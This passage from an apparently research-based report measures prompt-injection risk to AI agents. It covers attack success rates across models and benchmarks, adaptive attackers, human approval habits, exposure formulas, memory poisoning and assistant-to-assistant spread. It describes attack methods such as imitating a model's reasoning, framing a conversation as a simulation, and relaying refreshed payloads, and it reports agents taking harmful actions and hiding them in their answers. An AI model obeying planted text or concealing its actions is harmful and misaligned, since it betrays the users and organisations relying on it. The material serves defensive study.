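However, job applicants plant text to get ahead, while most commands on web pages are meant to disrupt AI tools or keep them out. Khodayari and colleagues found 1,257 pages with commands meant to promote something. Even if all of them were in Common Crawl, they would make up only about one page per million, and résumés with instructions would be nearly 700 times as common. The true gap is probably smaller, because the résumé detectors, unlike the web search, could recognise a command in any wording.

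It makes sense that people plant more text where they have more to gain. An applicant wants a particular job and has good reason to think a model will read the application, while most web pages are not competing for anything a model decides. Khodayari and colleagues also found higher rates of planted text on job and shopping sites than on other sites of similar popularity.

But the size of the reward cannot be the whole explanation. Stealing a company's secrets could be worth far more than getting an interview, yet only 13 instances tried to obtain secrets. A site owner doesn't know whether an agent with access to anything valuable will ever visit, so the expected gain may be tiny. Serious thieves also have more reason to avoid familiar phrases, and may prefer email, where they can choose the victim. Banks and airlines would also benefit from a model's recommendation, but their sites had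 comparatively low rates. Khodayari and colleagues suggest that such companies control their websites more tightly.

A better test would compare product pages with personal blogs in the same archive. Like the résumé detectors, it would check the text a page displays against the text software extracts from it, so it would also find hidden text that contains no commands. This would take much more work than the résumé study because websites hide text for many ordinary reasons, such as closed menus and labels for blind users.

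## How often do current models give in to planted text?

In the trials by Khodayari and colleagues, models followed commands taken from live web pages only 1.6 per cent of the time. In the Wharton grading trials, two of the three leading models hardly changed their scores. Neither team revised its planted text after seeing how the models responded, which a determined attacker would do. Published success rates for other attacks range from zero to more than 80 per cent, and much of the variation comes from how researchers ran the tests.

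### What changes the rate

Testers can use fixed attacks, which they prepare in advance, or *adaptive attacks*, which they revise in response to the defence they face. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from Anthropic's system card, the safety report that a developer publishes with a model. In those results, fixed attacks on Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded in 0.5 per cent of single attempts. An automated adaptive attacker called Shade succeeded in 7.03 per cent of single attempts on the same model in a coding test, according to the technology news site VentureBeat. The two tests used different scenarios, so adaptation may not explain all of the fourteenfold difference.

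Attack success rates also depend on whether testers turn on the product's safeguards, such as classifiers that scan what the model reads or review risky actions before the agent takes them. Safeguards cut Shade's success rate from 7.03 to 2.09 per cent.

The setting can matter even more. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attempts on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model used a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6 per cent of cases without safeguards and 57.1 per cent with them.

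These tests mostly measure whether a model obeys a planted command, so a low rate is not evidence that the model resists data injection. They also miss delayed effects. Chu surveyed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and found no benchmark for attacks that take effect in a later session, such as planted text that an assistant saves to its memory.

### What developers report

Anthropic and OpenAI both use a benchmark that the security company Gray Swan built from attacks in its public competitions. It estimates the chance that at least one of several attack attempts in a scenario will succeed, then averages across scenarios. Anthropic's comparison used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, according to thespacelab.tv's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). The test in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) used 1,810 attacks from two competition rounds held that year.

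OpenAI also tests its models with GPT-Red, a model it trained to attack other models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the results for the GPT-5.6 family. Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Anthropic's launch page for the newest Claude Opus model.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Safeguards | Attack success rate | Source |
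|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Gray Swan | Not stated | Not stated | Equal lowest of any model tested; no rate quoted | Digital Matters |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | 1 | Not stated | 0.2% | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | 15 | Not stated | 2.0% | Schneier on Security |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's browser test, 129 scenarios | Not stated | Off | 3.7% | thespacelab.tv |
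| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic's browser test, 129 scenarios | Not stated | On | 0% | thespacelab.tv |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | 15 | On | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated indirect attacks | 1 | Not stated | 0.21% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | 15 | Not stated | 27.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | 15 | Not stated | 20.0% | Schneier on Security |
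| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's automated indirect attacks | 1 | Not stated | 3.77% | TechRepublic |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks | 15 | Not stated | 16.5% | Schneier on Security |
| Gemini 4 (Google) | No comparable figure | – | – | – | – |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0 per cent in Anthropic's comparison and 27.0 per cent in OpenAI's, so Opus 5's 2.0 per cent in the first and Astra's 8.5 per cent in the second are not directly comparable. Astra's rate was a little over two-thirds lower than Sol's in OpenAI's comparison. The same proportional reduction from Sol's 20.0 per cent in Anthropic's comparison would give Astra about 6 per cent, three times Opus 5's rate. This crude estimate suggests that Anthropic's models were still ahead on these attacks.

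Even the ranking of models within one family can change with the test. Among the GPT-5.6 models, Sol did worse than the less capable Terra and Luna on OpenAI's automated attacks, where Luna's rate was 2.94 per cent. But Sol was the most robust of the family on Gray Swan's attacks.

Claude Opus 5.5 has one known weakness that the Gray Swan result does not reflect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection evaluation listed, but is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in text that a user pastes into a prompt. For example, if an employee pastes in a customer's complaint and asks for a summary, the complaint arrives inside the employee's own message, with no marker to show that an outsider wrote it. Digital Matters found no percentage for the size of this regression in the parts of the card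 it could extract.

Google does not appear to have published a comparable figure for Gemini 4. The security company PromptArmor says its benchmark, *FrontierBreach*, is the only one it knows of on which any attack has succeeded against Gemini 4 Carbon. If so, the model is much more robust than earlier Gemini models, but PromptArmor is promoting its benchmark and has a reason to stress that attacks failed on others. Smaller models may be improving too. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands*, reports progress with Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic designed for quick, repetitive work.

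### A competition with 464 attackers

The largest set of human attacks on these models comes from a competition that Gray Swan ran in late 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 distinct attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648 (about 3.2 per cent) succeeded. Several of the models' developers sponsored the competition and some of their staff helped write the paper, so it was not fully independent of them. However, participants devised the attacks themselves, and the website hid the models' names.

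In each scenario, an agent had an ordinary task, such as checking an inbox for urgent messages. The participant wrote text for one place an outsider could plausibly control, such as an email, a code comment or an advertisement on a web page. They could see the conversation up to that point and knew which harmful action to aim for. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took that action and its final answer gave no sign of it.

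The attack success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks on agents that called tools worked more often (4.82 per cent) than attacks on agents that operated a screen (3.13 per cent) or wrote code (2.51 per cent). Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, however, worked most often in screen-based tasks.

More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored similarly on a test of scientific knowledge, but attacks on Gemini succeeded almost twice as often. Dziemian and colleagues think a developer's training methods matter more than a model's general ability.

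The headline rates are lower than the rates of harmful action because an attack usually counted as successful only if it left no trace in the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 per cent of attempts and concealed it in roughly half of those. The paper's figures imply that Claude Opus 4.5 took the harmful action in about 2 per cent of attempts, four times its headline rate. A user who notices the problem in the agent's answer may still be too late to stop a payment or recover deleted files.

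Many tasks can also be open to attack even when few attempts succeed. Participants successfully attacked Claude Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final count.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on single-turn vulnerability, because real attackers rarely see the conversation or know the target so precisely. This is doubtful for skilled attackers, because the rates are averages over every attempt, including those by beginners. A small number of skilled participants had a large influence on the results, and an expert with the same information should do better than the average.

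After the competition, Gray Swan reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model, including two that had not taken part. The attacks worked 2.5 per cent of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 53 per cent on Qwen3 VL 235B. They worked 16 per cent of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, one of the two added models, compared with 45 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The 44 attacks in this set that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models between 44 and 81 per cent of the time. None of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model will read the text therefore has good reason to practise on the most robust one. One participant wrote a family of 63 near-identical attacks that presented the conversation as a simulation with its own controls. These attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

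Gray Swan gave developers the attacks on their own models, and a company that trains on those attacks will look better when its models are tested on them again. New rounds with new scenarios help correct for this. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan had held five more rounds by August 2026, and a three-week public bounty is now open for attacks on the agent software that companies use in production.

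### Attackers who revise their attacks

In October 2025, Nasr and co-authors reported in *The Attacker Moves Second* that published defences failed against attackers who adapted to them. Dziemian and colleagues cite it as evidence that adaptive attacks can easily get past defences with a reported attack success rate of zero.

OpenAI has since automated this kind of attacker. Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026) explains that GPT-Red sends an attack, watches the response and tries again. OpenAI trained it alongside defending models, rewarding the attacker for causing failures and the defenders for resisting while finishing their tasks. On a copy of Gray Swan's arena, GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of the scenarios it had not trained on, while human attackers succeeded in only a small share.

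GPT-Red also succeeded against a live AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising on a simulated version, it got the agent to cut one item's price to 50 cents, list an expensive new item for the same amount and cancel another customer's order.

OpenAI has trained every release since GPT-5.3 to resist GPT-Red's attacks. One attack imitates the model's own reasoning, so that the model mistakes the attacker's conclusion for one it has already reached. This attack succeeded against GPT-5.1 more than 95 per cent of the time but works on GPT-5.6 Sol less than 10 per cent of the time. How well an attacker develops an idea can matter more than the idea itself. When participants in the Gray Swan competition used the same general idea, it had the highest average success rate of their 27 strategies, at only 4.3 per cent.

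Training against an automated attacker seems to help less when the attacks come from elsewhere. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the success rate of OpenAI's own automated attacks fell about eighteenfold, from 3.77 to 0.21 per cent. The success rate of Gray Swan's attacks fell about threefold, from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent. The two measures count attempts differently, but this explains little of the difference between the improvements. Astra may have learned to resist GPT-Red's kind of attack better than planted commands in general.

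In another test, OpenAI gave a browsing agent access to a simulated message board containing instructions to do things such as disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52 per cent of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so Sol's figure is not a typical failure rate. But it is evidence that a model with a rate below 4 per cent on one test can fail about half the time on another.

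The gap between test results was even wider for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Its Auto Mode replaces requests for the user's approval with an automatic safety check. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that an outside firm hired by Anthropic ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and no attempt succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then succeeded in roughly 60 to 80 per cent of a small number of attempts, using a targeted attack that never told the model to do anything harmful.

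These results are compatible. The 720 failures are good evidence about the 72 scenarios, but not about a method that none of them contained. Rehberger's rate measures how reliably one attack worked after an expert had developed it, not how often other attackers would find a similar one.

### How repeated attempts add up

An attacker who fails can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds of another, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

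Anthropic has reported that adaptive attackers succeed in 1 per cent of attempts, which PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* calls a meaningful risk and not a solved problem. At that rate, 100 independent attempts have about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success, and 69 attempts have an even chance. At Claude Opus 5's single-attempt rate of 0.2 per cent, 100 attempts have about an 18 per cent chance, and an attacker needs about 350 attempts for an even chance.

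Measured results are lower than those the formula gives, sometimes much lower. The table compares the two, using figures from Schneier on Security, VentureBeat and, for Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
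| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

The main reason is probably that scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose a model always gives in to one scenario in 100 and never to the other 99. Its average rate is 1 per cent after one attempt and after 100, because repeating an attack that always or never works doesn't change the outcome. If every scenario instead had a 1 per cent chance on each attempt, the rate after 100 would be 63 per cent. Most real tests fall between these extremes. As long as each scenario's odds stay fixed and attempts within it are independent, applying the formula to the average rate can overstate the result but not understate it.

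Attempts may also be too similar to count separately, since a thousand rewordings of one idea may all fail for the same reason. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, warns that a large collection of attacks may repeat the same one many times, and reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack.

The formula can also underestimate the risk when attackers learn from their failures, because later attempts are then more likely to succeed than the first. Nobody could have predicted Rehberger's result from 720 failures. In the competition, successes against each model kept accumulating at a roughly steady rate, so the participants did not run out of ideas.

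For an attacker with many targets, the expected number of successes is the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate, whether or not the attempts are independent. If a million emails with planted instructions reached assistants that each followed such instructions 0.2 per cent of the time, the attacker could expect about 2,000 to work. But if all the assistants run the same model, the actual number could be far from 2,000, because one wording may work on nearly all of them or nearly none.

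### Are models becoming hard to fool?

The case for optimism is that models are improving quickly. In one comparison, the 15-attempt rate fell from 5.5 to 2.0 per cent with Anthropic's newer Opus model, and OpenAI's models also improved greatly from Sol to Astra. Opus 5 later recorded no failures in 129 browser scenarios with safeguards on, which The Decoder reported under the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. But even if those scenarios were a random sample of browser tasks, the true failure rate could still be about 2 per cent.

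The companies themselves are more cautious. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection might never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, likewise writes that prompt injection is not a technical problem "you 'solve' and move on".

A casual attacker who copies a known attack into a web page will now rarely control one of the best current models. The evidence does not support the same optimism about experts who study a particular product, since adaptive attacks have repeatedly broken systems with excellent scores. Many deployed systems also run older or cheaper models, so the best published rates don't apply to them.

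The protection a low success rate offers also depends on how often an attacker can try. A job applicant may get one chance with each employer and cannot see how the model responded, so the rate for a single attempt is a reasonable guide. An attacker targeting mail assistants can send thousands of messages at little cost and needs only one to work, so even a rate of 0.2 per cent may be too high if the assistant can forward confidential files. For mail assistants, the rate after many attempts is a better guide, and it should come from a test with the same tools and safeguards that the assistant will have.

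## How many decisions have been handed to models so far?

The damage a successful attack can do depends partly on how many organisations let models read outsiders' text and how much they let the models decide. The broadest adoption figures come from a U.S. Census Bureau survey that asks businesses whether they used AI in the past two weeks. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20 per cent said yes from December 2025 to early May 2026.

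Small firms pull that average down. Among businesses with at least 250 employees, the rate was 37 per cent. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers to a longer set of questions from about 117,000 businesses, collected between November 2025 and February 2026. About 18 per cent of firms had adopted AI, and firms expected that share to reach about 22 per cent within six months. Weighted by number of employees, the adoption rate was 32 per cent.

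Much of the apparent growth came from a change in the survey question. Until November 2025, it covered AI used "in producing goods or services", but it now covers AI used in any business function. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), adoption had grown by 68 per cent, or 3.9 percentage points, in the year before the change, which implies a rate of a little under 10 per cent. By the end of 2025, the rate was about 18 per cent. The old wording also explains the low estimate in Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That’s not happening*, which put the employment-weighted share at 11 per cent and falling. An employer that used a model to sort job applications could truthfully have answered no to the old question, so the new figures are the better guide here. They have risen slowly, with no significant change among firms with fewer than 20 employees.

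Bonney and colleagues found that most adopters used AI narrowly, with 57 per cent using it in three functions or fewer, most often in sales and marketing. Among firms whose workers used generative AI, 47 per cent reported document analysis, the listed task closest to reading outsiders' text, though many of those documents must be the firm's own. Only about one in ten of the businesses approached responded. The survey also counts firms rather than entry points, so a shop with one chatbot counts the same as a bank with hundreds of agents reading its mail.

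Agents are spreading mainly in large companies. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,719 people, conducted in May and June for McKinsey, a consultancy that advises companies on AI. Among respondents from companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40 per cent said their employer was scaling agents in at least one function, meaning it had gone beyond experiments and pilots, up from 27 per cent the year before. The share at smaller companies stayed at 22 per cent. Within any one function, the figures are much lower. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* gives 12 per cent for IT, 11 per cent for knowledge management and 10 per cent for software engineering.

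Small businesses show the same gap between using AI and using agents. Goldman Sachs surveyed 2,473 graduates of its small business programme in August 2026, and 86 per cent used AI, according to The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026). Only 18 per cent used agents, The Tribune's *AI adoption rises sharply among US small businesses* (2026) reports. The 86 per cent figure is more than four times the Census rate, but graduates of a bank's business course are not typical owners.

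### Three degrees of delegation

Adoption rates don't show who makes the decision. A model can *summarise* outsiders' text for a person who then decides, *recommend* a verdict or action for a person to approve, or *decide or act alone*.

The closest Census question is whether AI augments workers' tasks, replaces them or creates new ones. Two-thirds of the firms that used AI reported only augmentation. That could include a summary, a recommendation, or a ranking that a recruiter accepts every time without reading the résumés. The answers are therefore weak evidence of how much people check AI output, and more detailed evidence has to come from particular kinds of work.

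### Hiring

Surveys of employers differ widely on AI in hiring. SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, surveyed 1,908 of them in December 2025. The other polls come from two companies that serve job seekers. Resume Genius, which makes résumé-building software, ran the poll described in *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* (Bramwell, 2026) and another in June. MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* gives the highest figure for automatic rejection.

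| Survey | Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| SHRM | HR professionals | 27% use AI in recruiting |
| Resume Genius, reported by Bramwell in March 2026 | US hiring managers | 35% use AI to screen or rank applications |
| Resume Genius, June 2026 | US hiring managers and team members | 58% use AI to screen applications |
| MyPerfectResume | Employers | 65% say AI rejects some applicants before a person looks |

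The rise from 35 to 58 per cent in three months is probably not real growth. The two polls offered different lists of uses, and Resume Genius gives the size of its June sample as both 1,500 and 1,000. SHRM asked which areas of HR had adopted AI, so its figure may miss managers who paste résumés into a chatbot. All four figures depend on what respondents said about their own employers.

The poll that Bramwell describes is the most useful on delegation. Of the managers surveyed, 22 per cent said AI gave only administrative support, and 32 per cent said it recommended or ranked candidates while people made every final decision. Another 19 per cent said it screened out some candidates under rules set by people, and 6 per cent said it could advance or reject candidates with limited human review. So AI rejects applicants at about a quarter of the companies, according to these answers, far below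 MyPerfectResume's 65 per cent. Some of the difference may come from what people call AI, because an application form that turns away anyone without a work permit also rejects people automatically, without a language model.

Employers may also misjudge their own practice. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the UK, spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 (Keystone Law, 2026). It concludes in *Recruitment rewired* that many employers with automated recruitment are "likely relying on solely automated decisions", meaning decisions that significantly affect people and have no meaningful human involvement. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) adds that most of the employers had thought their tools only supported decisions, though its summary omits the regulator's "likely". A sample of 30 employers does not establish a national rate, and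 not every automated recruitment tool is a language model. But if employers commonly mistake a model's decision for their own, the polls understate how often models decide alone.

Some employers are putting people back into the hiring process. The Irish Times' *Just one in 20 job applications gets as far the interview stage* (2026) reports a survey of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries by the hiring platform Greenhouse, in which 49 per cent were adding human input at an earlier stage to monitor AI decisions better. In the same survey, 41 per cent were using AI to interview candidates, a share expected to reach 63 per cent next year. These interviews give applicants another entry point, because a model processes their answers. The Irish Times also says that AI filters reject the vast majority of applications, but the survey figures it quotes show only that five in 100 reach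 an interview and don't separate rejections by models from rejections by people.

### Reviews, court filings and customer requests

Models write many peer reviews, although people still decide which papers a conference accepts. Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, classified 15,899 reviews for ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated, or 21 per cent of the total. It found some AI involvement in more than half. Pangram also ran the detector on reviews for ICLR 2022, which predate ChatGPT, and reports that it classified none of them as fully AI-generated.

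ICML's hidden phrases caught only about 1 per cent of reviews, but they missed many kinds of AI use, so that result doesn't conflict with Pangram's. Pangram's figure has a different weakness as a measure of delegation, because it is based on the wording of a review. Some reviewers may have read the paper, formed an opinion and had a model write up their notes, while others may have handed over the whole job. Reviewers who only wanted help with the prose may never have given the model the manuscript, in which case text planted in the manuscript could not have reached the model.

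The Census survey covers private employers, so it leaves out courts and public agencies. The rulings on planted text show that courts differ in their use of AI. Judge Spader's court in Connecticut used no AI to review filings, while the court in Parauapebas had the AI tool Galileu. Two courts are too few to estimate a national rate of AI use.

Customer service agents also read whatever the public sends them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found agents sorting customer requests with considerable independence, but customer service made up no more than a few per cent of the agent activity in the study. That share is based on actions rather than customers, so it does not show how many cases agents closed without a person.

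### Agents at work

The same Anthropic study has the most detailed data on how independently agents act. It covers 998,481 tool calls made through Anthropic's public interface for developers in late 2025 and early 2026. Each call is one use of a tool, such as reading a file or sending a message. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering.

Claude classified the calls, because privacy rules kept staff from reading them. By its judgement, 80 per cent came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8 per cent of the actions appeared irreversible. A person appeared to be involved in 87 per cent of calls for the simplest tasks, but in only 67 per cent of calls for complex work.

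These figures are only partly reassuring. Anthropic could not see what its customers did with an agent's output, so a person may have later reviewed some calls that showed no supervision. But a person can also be involved "in some way" without approving each action. The low share of irreversible actions is also weaker evidence about data theft than it seems. In EchoLeak, confidential data left inside an ordinary image request, which a classifier could easily treat as harmless if it looked at that request alone.

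According to Anthropic, the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. In McKinsey's survey, 31 per cent of respondents from large companies said their employers were scaling such agents. Agents that do the work are not always allowed to merge it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes engineers at Adobe and the vehicle company Nuro who let agents work unattended, in Nuro's case overnight, and then review the finished pull requests. Anthropic chose these customers as success stories, so they may not be typical.

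### How carefully do people approve?

Claude Code originally asked its user to approve each action by default. Anthropic's autonomy study found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval about 20 per cent of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent.

Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as users monitoring the agent instead of approving each step. They may have been monitoring the quality of its work, but people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 per cent) or because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 per cent). Those reasons show that people were watching for poor results more than for an attack, and they may interrupt after an attacker has taken the data.

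Newer data from Anthropic also casts doubt on step-by-step approval. Users approved 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are safe and a careful user would approve them. But users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude presented, so they seem to pay more attention to a plan for the whole task than to one command in a long series.

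In a controlled test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to complete a coding session without knowing which behaviour the test was measuring. Partway through, the software replaced one permission request with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. About 17 per cent refused when the request came early in the session, compared with about 5 per cent when it came after 50 or more others.

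The testers were not working on their own projects, so developers may do better when their own files are at risk. Boredom with a paid task could also explain part of the decline. But 13.6 per cent is so low that even a large improvement would leave many dangerous commands approved. On this evidence, a person who approves every action may add little protection, and a count of systems with a "human in the loop" overstates how much people check. The hiring polls are similarly limited, because they record whether a person makes the final decision but not how often that person departs from the model's ranking.

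Anthropic used the test to argue for less human approval. Its automatic check, Auto Mode, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, and on 14 August 2026 it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several subscription plans. In October, Anthropic announced the same change for most Claude apps on those plans. Anthropic designed the comparison and benefits when customers let its agents run for longer. The test also used openly dangerous commands, unlike the attack Rehberger later used to get past Auto Mode, so it doesn't show whether people or Auto Mode would do better against a well-disguised attack.

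The default still leaves the user some decisions. When the check blocks an action, Claude may look for a safer route or ask for permission. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

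## How does each further delegation add to the exposure?

When an organisation hands a model one more task, the model may read more text from outsiders, gain another action for them to exploit, or lose a person who used to check its work. A simple formula separates these effects. For each entry point over a given period:

expected harm = documents read × share with planted text × chance that the model gives in × chance that no later check stops the result × loss per bad outcome

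A deployment's total exposure is the sum over its entry points.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model reads 100,000 job applications a year and 1 per cent of them contain planted text. The model follows the planted text in 5 per cent of those applications, and a reviewer catches 80 per cent of the resulting errors.

| Case | Documents | Planted text | Model gives in | No check stops it | Bad outcomes |
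|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100,000 | 1% | 5% | 20% | 10 |
| No reviewer | 100,000 | 1% | 5% | 100% | 50 |
| No reviewer, twice the volume | 200,000 | 1% | 5% | 100% | 100 |
| The same, with a better model | 200,000 | 1% | 0.5% | 100% | 10 |

Removing the reviewer multiplies the bad outcomes by five, and doubling the volume doubles them. The model's failure rate must then fall tenfold, from 5 to 0.5 per cent, to get back to ten bad outcomes.

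Removing a reviewer adds more exposure if the reviewer was good at catching errors. In Anthropic's test of permission requests, only 13.6 per cent of testers refused a clearly dangerous command. A reviewer who caught errors at that rate would have missed about 43 of the 50, so removing the reviewer would let through only about seven more.

The catch rate also has to be measured on attacks that have already fooled the model, because these may be harder to spot than the average attack. In the product-recommendation tests by Wang and colleagues, the user's approval was the last check, and the attack raised approval in all 18 combinations of test environment and simulated user. A log of the agent's actions may not help much either. Dziemian and colleagues note that most agent products provide one, but that its length and complexity make it very hard for a person to inspect.

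An entry point where attacks rarely succeed can still be the most dangerous one. Suppose each of the ten bad hiring outcomes a year costs the company $2,000, for a total of $20,000. Suppose also that its mail assistant reads a million emails a year, ten of which contain planted text. If the assistant follows that text 0.2 per cent of the time and there is no later check, an attack succeeds once every 50 years on average. If a success exposes secrets worth $5 million, the expected loss is $100,000 a year, five times the loss from hiring.

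### Each new source can reach every action

An agent might read five sources (email, calendar invitations, shared files, web pages and a customer form) and take four actions (send a message, delete a file, change a record and make a payment). Text from any source could trigger any action, which makes 20 pairs. Adding one source and one action brings the total to 30, or 50% more.

Attackers may be unable to use some pairs of source and action because the software keeps the two apart, but designers can misjudge this separation. In the attacks on Google's assistants, the agent that read calendar invitations could not control devices in the home, but it passed event titles to a central model that could.

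*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, proposes a measure for such routes. The survey maps the stages of a system and how each can influence others, then counts the fewest steps from any untrusted input to any privileged action. A short distance is a warning, but the measure records only the shortest route, so adding a tenth route of the same length leaves it unchanged even though the number of pairs rises.

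*Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) instead counts the medium- and high-risk tools that an agent can see at each step. It also includes a risk-weighted version, because a plain count gives a money transfer the same weight as a calendar edit. Both versions count actions but not the outsiders who can write to the agent.

Software engineers faced the same problem long before language models. Howard, Pincus and Wing, in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, proposed counting a system's opportunities for attack instead of its bugs. According to Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, the researchers listed 20 Windows features that attackers often used, such as open network connections and guest accounts, weighted each by how likely it was to be attacked, and added up the weights for seven versions. Windows Server 2003 had the smallest total.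 The ranking broadly matched how the versions had fared against computer worms, but the weights came from expert judgement, and the method included no guidance on setting them for other software.

Manadhata and Wing replaced the expert's list with a general rule based on a system's entry points, the parts of its code that receive data from outside, and its exit points, the parts that send data out. Each point adds to the attack surface according to the damage an attacker could do through it, divided by the effort of using it. The metric deliberately leaves out the number of bugs in the code, because a vendor cannot know which flaws people will discover later but can limit what an attacker could do with them.

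That reasoning suits language models, since nobody can list the wordings that will successfully attack a model next year. The metric's total fits less well because it is a sum. A new entry point adds only its own contribution, whereas a new source for an agent forms a pair with every action the agent already has. Manadhata and Wing also use their metric only to compare similar systems. It makes sense to limit pair counts the same way, because a mail assistant with 30 pairs is not necessarily more dangerous than a coding agent with 20.

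### Memory makes one reading last

The formula treats each document as a single chance to do harm, but planted text that an assistant saves to its memory can affect every later task that uses that memory. If each of the ten successes in the worked example saved a false note that distorted 20 later decisions, the same number of documents would cause 200 bad outcomes.

Later checks also become weaker. A recruiter who doubts a score can open the résumé, but a user who gets slanted advice three weeks later has no reason to connect it with a forgotten web page. Chu argues that there may be nothing unusual to detect when the text enters memory or when it takes effect.

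Getting text into memory can be easy. Chu's survey cites an attack called MINJA that planted memories 98.2 per cent of the time using only ordinary queries to the agent. The share of attacks that change a later decision could be lower. The companies whose "Summarize with AI" buttons wrote to assistants' memories were evidently hoping for this kind of lasting effect.

### One assistant's output is another's input

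An employee may ask an assistant to write a report, and a colleague may then ask a second assistant to summarise it. The text the second assistant reads comes from inside the company, but an outsider may have influenced it.

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured how far an attack could travel this way. The researchers built 36 simulated workplaces and social settings, each with 3 to 12 people. Each person had an assistant with its own private memory, and the assistants could not communicate directly. Users asked their assistants to read, write and edit files, which the users then shared. At the start, one file contained planted text. For the attack to spread, an assistant had to save the text's goal in memory and later write the attack into an unrelated file. Another assistant then had to read that file and save the goal in its own memory.

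The attacker also ran an outside server. The planted text told each assistant to send its new files there, and the server added a fresh copy of the text and sent them back. Without the server, the text tended to degrade as assistants summarised and reworded it.

The table shows how far the attack spread when every assistant in a simulation used the same model. A chain has one link when the original file infects an assistant, two when that assistant's file infects another, and so on.

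| Model | Assistants that saved the attacker's goal | Runs with at least one link | Two links | Four links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 80% | 57% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 78% | 67% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 99% | 92% | 61% |
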